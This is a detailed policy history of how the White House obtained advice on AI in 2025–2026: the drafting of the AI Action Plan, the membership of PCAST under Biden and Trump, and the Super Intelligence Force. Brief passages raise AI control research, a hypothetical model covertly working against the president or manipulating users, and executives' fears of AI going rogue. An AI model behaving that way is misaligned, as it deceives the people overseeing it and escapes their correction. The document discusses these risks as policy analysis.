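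Some agencies corrected technical details, and others argued that they lacked the staff or money for a task. Many wanted Ball to mention them more often. The method protected the draft from the gradual weakening that long reviews can cause, but no agency had to judge the plan as a whole, including its assumptions about the pace of AI progress. A scientist at the Department of Energy might approve a paragraph about test facilities without being asked whether the overall strategy made sense if Anthropic's forecast was right.

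Offices within the White House received the entire text about a month before its release, so political staff could comment on all of it. It is not known what they changed. Ball said that he could not repeat what other people had said in internal discussions, and that nothing he cared about deeply had been left out. If that is true, the political staff may have asked for little, but it is more likely that he had written a draft they already liked. Ball recalled that the White House personnel office asks recruits questions to test whether they can predict the president's position on an issue they have never discussed with him. A drafter who passes that test will bring the president's politics to the first draft.

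At the CSIS event, Kratsios traced one of the plan's major ideas, exporting complete packages of American AI from chips to applications, to his work in Trump's first term. He had tried to persuade foreign ministers to remove equipment made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, but found that the United States had no convenient package to offer instead.

The introduction to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) carries the names of Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, who had become national security adviser while the plan was being drafted. The three took responsibility for the plan but did not necessarily write it. Sacks's contribution to the text is especially hard to identify, although Ball thanked him publicly on leaving. Rubio's most visible effect was indirect, through his reorganization of the National Security Council's staff in late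 May. According to Ball, much of the staff's technology work then passed to OSTP.

Most of this history relies on Ball's account, including the date of the first draft, the design of the review and his share of the writing. His two interviews agree on the main points, but this proves little because he is the source of both. He had an obvious interest in being known as the author of a well-received document, though he was frank about his weaknesses, explaining that he left partly because he expected to be only a "b plus" manager of the plan's implementation. The order and the signatures confirm that OSTP formally led the work, and nothing Kratsios said at CSIS contradicts Ball.

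### From submission to final text

Government testing of advanced AI models is the clearest example of a request that reappears in the plan. Anthropic had asked the administration to keep the AI Safety Institute, to have NIST develop national security tests with the military and intelligence agencies, and to hire people who understood both AI and security. By the time the plan came out, the institute had become CAISI. The plan recommends that CAISI test the most advanced models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and that agencies recruit leading AI researchers. Both documents use the same phrase, "in partnership with frontier AI developers", to describe how the testing should be done.

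After the release, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected its submission. They do match it, but the submission may not have caused them. The institute already had testing agreements with American companies, and officials could have continued this work without Anthropic's advice. The plan also omits the most demanding measure Anthropic wanted, compulsory testing if the evidence came to justify it.

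The origin of the section on interpretability and control is less certain. Interpretability researchers examine the inside of an AI model to work out why it gives a particular answer. Control research aims to keep a system within set limits, and robustness research aims to make it resist inputs designed to fool it. The plan acknowledges that developers often cannot explain a model's output, which makes the model hard to predict and therefore risky to rely on where lives are at stake. It recommends a research program led by DARPA, with CAISI and the NSF, and an event at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

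This is a sound scientific judgment, and close to Prabhakar's public description of AI models as black boxes in 2023. Anthropic is known for interpretability research but did not include it in its national security recommendations. Ball may have been the source. He told Frazier and colleagues that the argument over political bias in AI quickly leads to deeper questions, such as what is happening inside a model, what values it has, and whether it is manipulating its users. He imagined a future model that worked against the president in ways too subtle for anyone to notice. Concern about political bias, which was popular among Trump's supporters, could therefore also justify the interpretability research that safety scientists wanted.

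The plan's main demand on ideological bias was already in Trump's order of January 23, two weeks before the request for comments opened, so it did not have to come from a submission. The order required AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The plan turned this into three recommendations. NIST should remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its guide to managing AI risks. The government should buy large language models, the kind behind chatbots, only from developers that ensure their systems are objective and free from "top-down ideological bias". CAISI should check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship.

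Microsoft and IBM had cited the NIST guide in their submissions as a basis for regulation, so the first of those recommendations altered a document that parts of the industry valued. The plan has no test for deciding whether a model is objective. On the day of the release, Trump also signed an order on what he called "woke AI". Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who interviewed Ball, said the order read as if it had two authors, with a fierce preamble followed by cautious rules for government purchasing. Ball partly agreed, but he defended the policy and said that worry about political bias had helped draw him to AI policy.

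His answer makes it hard to separate the political passages from the technical ones by who wrote them. Trump's campaign had made an issue of bias in AI, and the staff member with the most control over the technical text shared that concern, so political staff did not necessarily insert the passage over OSTP's objections.

### No mention of AGI

The terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" do not appear in the plan's introduction or three main parts, as reproduced in the online archive AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). Nor does the plan give a year by which the government expects AI to reach any level of ability. Its closest thing to a forecast is a warning that the most powerful systems "may pose novel national security risks in the near future", such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. In another passage, the government expects America's rivals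 to have comparable systems before long. Elsewhere the plan refers loosely to vastly expanded abilities that AI could have in the future and to breakthroughs that may transform the field.

OSTP's 2016 report included a dated forecast that later readers could check. The 2025 plan has none, although OSTP had received a specific forecast from Anthropic, a leading developer. The plan kept some of what Anthropic recommended but left out the forecast, which was the reason Anthropic gave for acting urgently.

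The introduction even states that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". This would be a bold prediction if AI were about to match Nobel Prize winners and work for weeks without supervision. The plan's section on workers is more cautious. It recommends retraining people who lose jobs to AI and having the Labor Department plan for a range of possible effects. The introduction's claim looks like a political promise, and the section on workers seems to have been written by someone who was not sure it would hold.

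Ball's interviews suggest why the plan avoids the subject. He summed up its message as a belief that the country could take useful steps immediately, without speculating about the distant future or passing a major new law. He also said that a White House chief of staff can look ahead only about ten days. Some prominent conservatives called even the plan's modest introduction utopian because it mentioned AI that could read ancient scrolls, though researchers had already used AI to do so. A sentence about AGI by 2027 would have met much more resistance.

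Leaving out a date for AGI is defensible, because more electricity, better tests and research into how models work are useful whether AGI is two years away or thirty. A wrong forecast could also have discredited the rest of the plan. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, noted that the plan emphasized near-term actions over long-term vision, but did not consider this necessarily a fault.

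The argument is much weaker for exports of advanced chips, where the right policy depends heavily on how soon AGI will arrive. In March, Anthropic had asked the government to restrict sales of the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market that is useful for running powerful models. The plan recommends stricter enforcement of existing controls and new controls on parts for chip-making machines, but Ball acknowledged to Statecraft that it does not specify which chips the United States should withhold. The administration allowed H20 exports to go ahead in the same month it released the plan. The officials who made that decision may have had a view on when AGI would arrive, but the Action Plan does not provide one.

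The plan could have informed the president indirectly by setting up a way to follow progress. Under the plan, CAISI is to assess what American and foreign models can do, and the intelligence agencies are to collect information on foreign AI projects and share it with OSTP and others. Both are useful sources for a judgment about AGI, but no recommendation assigns anyone to combine them into such a judgment and keep it up to date. Ball thought the intelligence work would be among the hardest parts to carry out, and he said he was the wrong person to do it because he had few connections with the agencies.

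### Praise and criticism

The plan had a warmer reception than Ball expected, but much of the praise is poor evidence of its technical quality. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) quotes the oil company Chevron, which welcomed the promise of faster permits and more energy and would profit from both. Approval from groups that wanted more regulation than Trump did is more informative. ARI praised the section on interpretability and control, but warned that the rules on "objective" models and on funding for states could divide the parties. Anthropic approved of the provisions on testing and security, but still wanted strict export controls and standards requiring AI developers to be open about their work.

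Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI made the most practical criticism, finding that many provisions lacked clear deadlines, responsible agencies and funding. Ball maintained that the plan was unusually specific, with more than 90 recommendations that agencies could carry out under existing law and budgets, and that he had adjusted many of them to suit the available staff and funds. The text partly supports both sides. Many recommendations name a lead agency, but hardly any have a deadline, and relying on existing budgets does not guarantee enough money.

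Raj Korpan, writing for Brookings, objected that the plan relied on the NSF for research laboratories, computing resources and work on trustworthy AI while the administration was gutting that agency. Ball's answer about existing budgets does not resolve this objection, because a task designed to fit an agency's budget in the spring may be unaffordable after a cut. The problem is worst for interpretability and other basic research, which companies have less reason to fund when it does not lead to a product.

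### What had been carried out by late 2026

OSTP coordinates the plan's implementation but cannot give agencies orders. Ball said that a blocked recommendation would go forward only if senior White House staff still cared about it, and that as a last resort someone would have to call the chief of staff.

The main official progress report is *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (Kratsios, 2026), a statement to a House subcommittee on January 14, 2026. Kratsios reported "tremendous progress" but did not say how many of the recommendations agencies had completed. He listed the Genesis Mission for AI in science and OSTP's September 2025 request for comments on regulations that hold back AI. The program to export American AI was still months from its formal launch. The table combines his statement with later events.

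| Recommendation | Progress by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ask the public which federal rules hinder AI | OSTP issued the request in September 2025 |
| Invest in science that uses AI | Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025, and agencies committed money to it in 2026 |
| Export complete packages of American AI | Trump signed an order in July 2025; the formal launch was still to come in January 2026 |
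| Screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA | OSTP issued a national policy |
| Test advanced models for national security risks | A June 2026 order set up voluntary tests for cyberattacks, but the testing center was short of money |
| Publish a new national plan for AI research | The plan did not appear in OSTP's White House news list between late May and the end of October 2026 |

Progress was easiest to see where OSTP could act alone or where Trump had signed an order. It was weakest on the research plan, which OSTP was responsible for writing. That plan matters for AGI because the Action Plan relied on it to set priorities for research into new kinds of AI and into interpretability and control.

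## PCAST under Biden and Trump

The Action Plan gave no official the job of judging how close AGI was. PCAST, the president's panel of mostly outside advisers, could do that job because it can study questions that fall between agencies and addresses its reports to the president. University scientists dominated Biden's council, which met with him twice in 2023 to discuss AI and sent him a report on AI in research in 2024. Trump's council consists almost entirely of company chiefs and investors. In October 2026 the White House asked it to study AI's risks.

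### How the council works

Each president recharters PCAST by executive order and chooses its members, who serve as volunteers. Its purpose, according to PCAST's *Supercharging Research* (2024), is to add to the scientific advice the president gets from his own staff and the agencies. Like the President's Science Advisory Committee, which Nixon abolished, PCAST can only persuade. It also reviews programs that several agencies share, including the computing research program that helped OSTP collect comments on the Action Plan.

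OSTP runs the council from day to day. In April 2024 the council had a staff of five, including an executive director and a health specialist. *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires—and just one scientist*, a Scientific American article first published by the journal Nature, reports that subcommittees do most of the council's work. According to the article, staff at the Science and Technology Policy Institute, the research center OSTP uses for longer studies, largely prepare the reports. The council members listed at the front of a report may therefore have written little of it, although they answer for its conclusions.

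The Federal Advisory Committee Act, the law on outside panels that advise the government, requires PCAST to announce its meetings in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. The Energy Department issues the announcements, such as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024), but questions go to an OSTP address. Meetings with the president can be private.

The minutes in PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025) show how a report gets from a working group to the president. On April 23, 2024, the council met by video for an hour to consider its report on AI in research. The mathematician Terence Tao and the physicist Laura Greene, who led the working group of ten council members, presented the findings. Other members questioned them, and the council then voted unanimously to accept the report. One member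 of the public spoke for two minutes after the vote, too late to affect the outcome. PCAST published the report six days later, with an opening letter to Biden from the whole council.

Open meetings can reveal doubts that a summary for the president leaves out. Tao's first example of AI's promise was that materials scientists had used it to predict millions of new, stable materials. Later in the meeting, Greene said that nobody in her field, which studies superconductors and similar materials, believed that the discoveries by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind would help identify new ones. The letter to Biden mentions AI's use in designing new materials but not her colleagues' skepticism.

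### Biden's council and its two briefings

In April 2024 Biden's council had 28 members, including its three co-chairs. According to the posts listed in PCAST's report, 18 were university professors or administrators and six worked for companies. The other four were Prabhakar, a climate specialist at a think tank, a former head of the Gates Foundation, and a former astronaut who had also run the federal weather and oceans agency. Nature counted 19 academics among 28 members, not including the chairs, so its count must have covered a slightly different group.

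Prabhakar shared the chair with Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at the California Institute of Technology, and Maria Zuber, a geophysicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Two of the three co-chairs therefore had jobs that did not depend on the president. The six company members included Nvidia's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer and the head of information security at Google Cloud. Only two, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and Joe Kiani of the medical device company Masimo, were chief executives.

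The council met privately with Biden on April 4, 2023, just over four months after the release of ChatGPT. In brief public remarks beforehand, Biden said they would discuss "the opportunities and the risks of artificial intelligence", Ambrose reported. Biden also drew attention to OSTP's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Five days before the meeting, Prabhakar had said in a speech that "deep-pocketed companies" were driving leading-edge AI research and that AI needed to do much more than serve business interests. She may have made the same point to Biden, but there is no public account of what the members told him.

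Members of the council briefed Biden on AI again in September 2023. McKenzie's *PCAST Backs Use of AI to Accelerate Scientific Research* (2024) records the briefing only in a photograph and its caption. GovCIO's *White House Science Advisors Tout Advances in AI Research* reports that the briefing was about AI's future role in research. Prabhakar described the council's 2023 discussion with the president similarly at the open meeting.

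Two sessions with the president in six months is unusually good access for an advisory panel, and far better than Nixon's scientists had over missile defense. The members also knew the subject well. But the surviving descriptions suggest that the talks moved from AI's general risks and opportunities to the narrower question of how scientists could use it. Neither description mentions AGI. Somebody may still have raised it, and if so, meeting notes could show that once Biden's papers are opened.

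In 2023, the council also set up a working group on generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site for government contractors, the group was to consult experts and the public about how to deploy the technology safely and securely, starting with a public meeting. This broad assignment could have led to questions about future systems, but the report that the council sent Biden a year later had a narrower subject.

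### The 2024 report on AI in research

Biden's executive order asked PCAST to report on the role AI could play in research on "major societal and global challenges". Tao reminded the meeting that other agencies were to study national security, jobs, education and the rest. Political staff probably controlled the drafting of the order, and so decided that the president's outside scientists would advise him on AI as a research tool. PCAST can choose its own subjects, so it could have written separately about where the technology was heading.

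The working group also consulted the White House. PCAST's slides for the meeting list Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, among the people the group heard from, along with an OSTP official and three people from a separate national advisory committee on AI. Consulting Buchanan was sensible because he knew what the order was meant to achieve, but it also meant that one of the president's aides had contributed to outside advice to the president.

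Most of the report explains how AI could speed up seven areas of science, from chip design to the study of human behavior. The most common method is to narrow a search. A chemist may have hundreds of thousands of candidate compounds for a drug but only enough money to test a few. An AI model trained on earlier results ranks the candidates, and the laboratory tests only the most promising. AI can also replace slow calculations with fast approximations. Tao said AI was already making parts of weather forecasting and climate modeling as much as a thousand times faster.

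The council acknowledged that AI models state falsehoods confidently and that nobody can fully trace how they reach an answer. It recommended checking their output by other means, such as an experiment, a conventional simulation or, in mathematics, software that verifies each step of a proof. This advice remains useful now that mathematicians need a reliable way to check proofs written by AI.

Its five recommendations were practical:

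- expand shared computing, data and models for researchers, mainly by paying in full for the National AI Research Resource, then a small pilot program
- give approved researchers secure access to more federal data
- support AI research that joins universities, companies and government laboratories
- require researchers to plan for the responsible use of AI
- try out new ways of combining human and AI work

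None of the report's chapters or findings is about AGI. The closest it comes is a sentence in the introduction, where the council wrote that fully replacing people with generative AI in real work was "still largely in the realm of the far future". In a later passage on autonomous laboratories, the council called expert human supervision "essential and highly desirable for decades to come". It gave no reasons for either timescale and named no result that would change its mind. Elsewhere it admitted that it was difficult to predict how and when AI would change scientific work, which is hard to reconcile with its confidence about the far future.

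These passages also mix a forecast with a preference. Calling supervision "essential" suggests that machines will not be good enough to work alone, while "highly desirable" suggests that people should stay in charge even if machines are good enough. The sentence about the far future goes on to describe AI assisting people, which the council plainly wanted. Both are reasonable, but a president deciding how urgently to act needs to know whether he is reading a forecast or a preference. OSTP's 2016 report was also wrong about timing, but it gave officials a date and milestones to check it against.

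Two and a half years later, the forecast looks much too cautious. AI has not replaced people in most real work, so the claim is not simply false. But AI systems can now finish a day's skilled programming by themselves, which is hard to reconcile with the "far future". If Biden drew any conclusion about AGI from this report, it was that he didn't need to think about it.

The council did not see AI as its main focus. In a letter to Biden reviewing its work, PCAST listed AI alongside industry, climate, health and national security, and said its recommendations on semiconductors and biomanufacturing had led to new prototyping centers. This is the council's own account of its influence, but it suggests that PCAST is most effective when it proposes something an agency can build or fund, which is very different from judging when AGI will arrive.

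### Trump's council

Trump reestablished PCAST with Executive Order 14177 on January 23, 2025, the same day he ordered the Action Plan. According to Fortune (2026), the order made it a matter of national security for the United States to achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It allowed PCAST up to 24 members, who were to have "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", as quoted in *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council*, a notice from AERA, an association of education researchers.

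The council had no members for the next 14 months. Biden had named his in less than eight months, but Trump had taken even longer in his first term, not reestablishing the council until October 2019. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, complained in a letter about the 2026 budget that the council had made no public effort to preserve American leadership in science. OSTP wrote and published the whole Action Plan during those months, with no outside advisers on the council to comment on its assumptions about AI's progress or its lack of a forecast.

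On March 25, 2026, Trump appointed 13 people, whom officials described in the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President's Council of Advisors* (2026) as the council's first members. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists their posts. By main occupation, nine are current or former heads of companies:

- Mark Zuckerberg of Meta
- Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google
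- Michael Dell of Dell Technologies
- Safra Catz and Larry Ellison, both of Oracle
- Lisa Su of AMD, the only member who also served under Biden
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia
- Jacob DeWitte of Oklo, which develops nuclear reactors
- Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems

Marc Andreessen, Fred Ehrsam and David Friedberg are mainly investors, although Ehrsam and Friedberg have also run companies. The only university scientist on the council is John Martinis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025 for work on quantum effects. R&D World counts seven technology company chiefs or founders, because it puts the two energy executives and Friedberg in other categories.

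Eight of the 13 have a direct business interest in AI. Meta and Google build AI models, Nvidia and AMD design the chips that run them, Dell sells the servers, Oracle rents out computing power, and Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies. DeWitte and Mumgaard could gain indirectly, since data centers need a lot of electricity. On Biden's council, four of the 28 worked for companies with a direct interest in AI.

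This breaks with Trump's own practice as well as Biden's. Taylor found that eight of the 15 people who served on Trump's first-term council were university scientists and only two were chief executives. The industry members of earlier councils were usually chief technology officers or heads of research. Kenny Evans, a science policy specialist at Rice University, told Nature that the members have historically reflected a president's priorities, and that this group's expertise was narrowly focused on AI, quantum technology and nuclear fusion.

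The co-chairs are Kratsios and David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was leaving his post as AI czar at the time. Neither is a scientist. As co-chair, Sacks kept a formal advisory role after leaving that post, and he held it when he reportedly objected to the draft executive order on AI that May. Sacks wrote that the council would make recommendations to ensure that America "leads—and wins" in AI. Kratsios put more weight on what new technologies would mean for American workers. Neither mentioned assessing how capable AI might become.

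| | Biden's council, April 2024 | Trump's council, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 28, including co-chairs | 13, plus two co-chairs |
| Co-chairs | Prabhakar and two university scientists | Kratsios and Sacks |
| From universities | 18 | 1 |
| Company heads or executives | 6 | 9 |
| Investors | None | 3, plus Sacks |
| Others | 4, including Prabhakar | Kratsios |
| Direct business interest in AI | 4 | 8, not counting the co-chairs |
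| Wait between charter and first members | Under 8 months | 14 months |
| Known work on AI | Briefings in April and September 2023; report in April 2024 | Risk study requested in October 2026 |

There is little public record of the council's work since its members were appointed. In early December 2026, the ten newest items on the White House news list for OSTP went back to May, and none covered a PCAST meeting or publication. OSTP could have announced a meeting elsewhere, since the law requires a notice in the Federal Register, not a press release. But it would probably have used the list to publicize a report by Zuckerberg, Huang and a Nobel laureate. The council's official page, the White House's *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026), gives its purpose as helping to strengthen American leadership.

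### The risk study of October 2026

In October 2026 the council received an assignment much closer to the question of AGI. The news organization Semafor reported on October 15 that the Super Intelligence Force had asked PCAST to study AI's risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of AI models. The force is the new White House body that coordinates the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026).

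The White House gave a slightly different account in a statement to the Associated Press, which ABC News carried on November 8. It said Trump himself had commissioned the council to report on risks. Both accounts probably refer to the same study, since a task force can act in a president's name. But the difference could affect what Trump reads. If PCAST reports to the task force instead of to him, he may get only what the task force's leaders choose to include in their own report, rather than PCAST's conclusions in its own words.

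The White House has not publicly said who will write the study or when it is due. The task force has 120 days to report. If that period began with its announcement on October 4, it would end around February 1, 2027, and PCAST would have to finish before then for its findings to be of use. Biden's council took almost six months to produce its AI report after the executive order asked for one, even though its members had already been working together for two years. No part of the new study had appeared in OSTP's news list by December 4.

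Trump's members don't have obvious expertise in all three subjects. Vaughan Cooper, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Pittsburgh, said in March that there was "not a single biologist" on the council, which now has to assess whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. No member works primarily in computer security either, whereas Biden's council included Google Cloud's chief information security officer. The Science and Technology Policy Institute or outside consultants could supply the missing expertise. If they do, their knowledge will matter more than the members' own, and PCAST should name the people it consults, as it did in 2024.

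The third subject, control of AI models, is the most closely related to AGI. Control means being able to stop a model, correct it and find out what it has done. Whether today's methods will be good enough depends on how capable future models become, so the council cannot say much about control without at least an implicit forecast. It could make the forecast explicit by describing the abilities at which current controls would fail and the tests that would detect those abilities. That would answer the question of how anyone would know that a dangerous level of AI was near, which the 2024 report did not address. But the request as reported does not ask when AGI will arrive, and a council in a hurry could write only about the failures of existing models.

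If PCAST follows its 2024 procedure, its members will discuss the study in an open meeting and vote on it, so outsiders will be able to hear what worried them. Details about weapons and weaknesses in power grids would have to stay secret, but that is a poor reason to withhold the council's thinking about control.

### Whether company chiefs should advise on AI

The objection to a council of company chiefs is that its advice could affect their own businesses. In the risk study, for example, if the council concluded that companies should be legally responsible when they lose control of a model, Meta and Google would bear the cost. If it recommended slowing the development of the most powerful models, Nvidia, AMD, Dell and Oracle could all lose sales. Eisenhower's scientists were useful because they could counterbalance agencies that wanted to build their own weapons, but many of the advisers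 on Trump's council have a stake in the outcome, as those agencies did.

This bias is hard to allow for because it can point in either direction. A company that sells AI chips benefits when investors and governments believe that AGI is close, because they buy more chips. But the same belief strengthens the case for keeping advanced chips from China, and the company would then lose a large market. Huang therefore has a reason to predict rapid progress in one discussion and play it down in another, so a president can't correct for Huang's interests simply by adding a few years to his predictions.

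Biden's council had this problem too, on a smaller scale. Four of the ten members of its AI working group came from companies with a direct interest in AI: Nvidia, Microsoft, AMD and Google. William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the open meeting that it was critical to authorize and fund the National AI Research Resource immediately. This national computing resource would need large numbers of the chips Nvidia sells. Dally's advice may well have been right, since the academics on the council wanted the resource for their own reasons and could disagree if they thought he was wrong. On Trump's council, Martinis would have to provide that check almost alone.

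Company leaders have knowledge that a president needs. They see models before release, know what the next generation of computing will cost, and hear from their researchers what is failing. OSTP's 2016 plan for following progress toward AGI depended on companies sharing this kind of information. Some of the new members also have technical expertise. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, according to the academy's *NAE Members Appointed to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026). Su, DeWitte and Mumgaard have doctorates from MIT, and Greene, who served on Biden's council, called Su and Martinis outstanding in science and technology.

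The record on forecasts also somewhat favors the companies. OSTP's 2016 report and PCAST's 2024 report both put human-level AI far away. Anthropic, which had a strong interest in being believed, told OSTP in 2025 that it could come within two years, and has so far been closer to the truth. The government's past panels did badly on this question, which is a problem for anyone who wants scientists without a stake in AI to advise the president. However, the 2024 panel included senior scientists from Nvidia and Microsoft, who approved the forecast along with everyone else, so putting company employees on a council is evidently not enough to produce a good forecast.

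Which companies the members come from also matters. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which build some of the most capable models, are not on Trump's council. Fortune noted the omission of OpenAI's Sam Altman and of Elon Musk, who has his own AI company. Only Zuckerberg and Brin come from companies that develop leading models. Most of the others sell to such companies or invest in them. They know the AI market very well, but a chip company's chief executive learns from his customers what an unreleased model can do. A head of research at one of the laboratories would know more and might be freer to express doubt, being less publicly tied to the share price.

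If companies know the frontier best, PCAST therefore has good reason to question them closely, but little reason to let their leaders write its conclusions. The council could take evidence from every leading laboratory, including those without a member, and leave the judgment to people with no commercial interest in the outcome. Trump's order allowed 11 more members after the first 13, and the White House said in March that further appointments would come "in the near future". The president could appoint a biologist, a computer security specialist and two or three AI researchers without company ties and still have more than half of those seats to fill.

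## Political staff, intelligence officials and company chiefs around Trump

Much of the advice Trump gets on AI comes from people outside OSTP. They include David Sacks, the investor who was his first AI czar; Susie Wiles, his chief of staff; Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; and the heads of the companies that build AI models. In October 2026 Trump brought several of them into a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

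### Sacks as AI czar

In December 2024, before taking office, Trump chose Sacks as his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. Before becoming a venture capitalist, Sacks was chief operating officer of the payments company PayPal and founded a business software company. His degrees are in economics and law. He served as a special government employee, a temporary status that let him stay at his investment firm.

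Sacks and Kratsios were formally near equals. In an order of January 23, 2025, which CustomsMobile reprints, Trump told both men and the national security adviser to review everything agencies had done under Biden's AI order. They also shared responsibility for the Action Plan, but only Kratsios and the national security adviser could decide which agency heads to consult about it. When PCAST finally got its members, AIP noted that Trump's order on the council, also signed on January 23, had indicated that Sacks and Kratsios would co-chair it. Kratsios also had a Senate-confirmed post, an office with its own staff, and the rank of assistant to the president, the highest on the White House staff.

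Sacks gave up the post in March 2026, but about two months later his objections reportedly stopped Trump from signing the May draft of the executive order on AI. This is the clearest sign of his influence. If the report is right, his influence depended on Trump's trust in him and continued after he lost the title.

Kratsios's role in AI testing grew during the period of about six months after Sacks left, when Trump had no AI czar. The vacancy may have contributed, because a czar and a science adviser compete for some of the same work, but the alarm over Claude Mythos would have given Kratsios more to do in any case.

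### Wiles and Vance

Wiles made her career in political campaigns. As chief of staff she oversees the people who control the president's schedule and paperwork. Her clearest formal role in AI dates from October 2026, when Trump had the Super Intelligence Force report to her as well as to him. Under Biden, too, Jeff Zients and Bruce Reed in the chief of staff's office had more control over AI policy than the science adviser did.

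A chief of staff can make agencies act, which OSTP can't. But if, as Dean Ball thought, a chief of staff can look only about ten days ahead, it is hard to interest her in a long-range forecast. She can consider a warning about a cyberattack next week, but she may put that day's urgent matters ahead of an estimate that AGI is three years away, unless someone can connect it to a decision the president must make soon.

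Vice President JD Vance is a member of the force, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026). In February 2025, he spoke for the administration on AI at a summit in Paris, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off. Neither fact shows that he decided anything, but a vice president can talk to the president alone and leave no written record, so any influence he had would be hard to see from outside.

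Vance, Sacks and Kratsios also come from the same professional circle. Sacks worked with Peter Thiel at PayPal, and Vance and Kratsios both worked for Thiel's investment firms. If all three gave Trump the same view of AI, he would have less reason to be persuaded by their agreement than if three strangers had reached that view separately.

### How company heads reach the president

Some company contact with the government goes through the science office. On December 18, 2025, representatives of 24 technology companies, including Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, met Kratsios, Energy Secretary Chris Wright and Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science. Long (2025), in *Tech industry met with White House to coordinate on Trump's science directives*, described it as the first official meeting on the Genesis Mission. The companies met the officials to coordinate on the program,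 which Trump had already ordered. Company heads who belong to PCAST also have a standing channel to the government.

The most powerful company heads can reach the president directly. In July 2025 Nvidia announced that Huang had met Trump in Washington, and that the government had assured the company it would license sales of the H20 chip to China. The announcement does not prove that Huang changed Trump's mind, but Trump did hear about the chip from the head of the company that sells it. It is not known whether anyone gave him a scientific estimate of when AGI might arrive to weigh against the case for selling the chip.

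### The meeting of September 29, 2026

In September 2026, leaders of technology companies expressed alarm about how fast AI was developing and the possibility that it could go rogue. Trump largely dismissed the warnings, according to Duster. On September 29 he hosted top executives of AI companies at the White House, where some of them signed a voluntary accord.

Stan reported that the signatories were Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk. Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign, although both had signed the commitments that Biden's staff negotiated in 2023. No European company signed or was asked to. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, also attended.

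The meeting put Trump in contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, which have no seat on PCAST. Their leaders would have been among the most useful people for a president to ask how close AGI was, because they could describe unreleased models.

The executives' public warnings are a better guide to what they told Trump than their signatures, which show what they accepted. If they repeated those warnings to him in person, he heard about the dangers of rapid progress directly from the people causing it. A company that calls its own product dangerous is more believable than one that calls it safe, since the warning could drive away customers or bring regulation. The executives still had an interest in which remedy was chosen, because an accord that left them to police themselves was much cheaper than a licensing law.

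The one-page accord sets no penalties or timeline. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the companies as effectively policing their own AI development. Trump has called the accord "morally binding". The 2023 commitments were voluntary too, until Biden's order gave part of them legal force.

The refusals matter because a system of self-policing would work better with Microsoft and Amazon in it. Both companies build models, and they also rent out much of the computing power that other AI companies use, so they can see how large a training run is becoming.

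### The Super Intelligence Force and its leaders

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, five days after the meeting. Three days before the announcement, he had told Axios that he would name an AI czar within three or four days. *Trump expected to tap DNI Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Lotz and Curi, 2026) reports that he also told the outlet Clayton would be a good option. The company heads' warnings may have contributed to the force's creation, but so may wider public unease, and their effects cannot be distinguished from the timing alone.

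Clayton chairs the force and is in effect the new AI czar. He had been intelligence director for only a few months, since his Senate confirmation hearing was on July 15, 2026. Before that he was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan and, in Trump's first term, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. CBS News' *Trump likely to pick Jay Clayton for AI czar, sources say* reported that the administration discussed letting him stay on as intelligence director, and he has kept both jobs.

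Ferguson, Emil Michael and Scott Kupor lead the force with him. Michael, a vice chair, holds the Pentagon research post that Kratsios filled temporarily in 2020. Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president, the defense secretary, the Treasury secretary and Sacks as members. By then Sacks held only an advisory position, as co-chair of PCAST.

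| Leader | Government post | Training and earlier career | Known work connected with the force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton | Director of national intelligence | Degrees in engineering, economics and law; corporate lawyer, SEC chairman, prosecutor | Chairs the force; helps run its group on the accord |
| Emil Michael | Pentagon research and technology chief | Law degree; executive at Uber | Vice chair; is to build a system for laboratories to report incidents |
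| Andrew Ferguson | Chairman of the FTC | Lawyer | Is separately investigating two of the accord's signatories |
| Scott Kupor | Director of the Office of Personnel Management | Law degree; managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz | Shares the leadership |

All four leaders have law degrees, and none has done AI research. Clayton studied engineering in the 1980s before going into law. Michael and Kupor know the technology business well. Kupor's old firm invests in AI companies, and Marc Andreessen of PCAST and Sriram Krishnan of the White House AI staff also came from there. Like Kratsios, these leaders can ask sensible questions about AGI but must rely on others to judge the answers.

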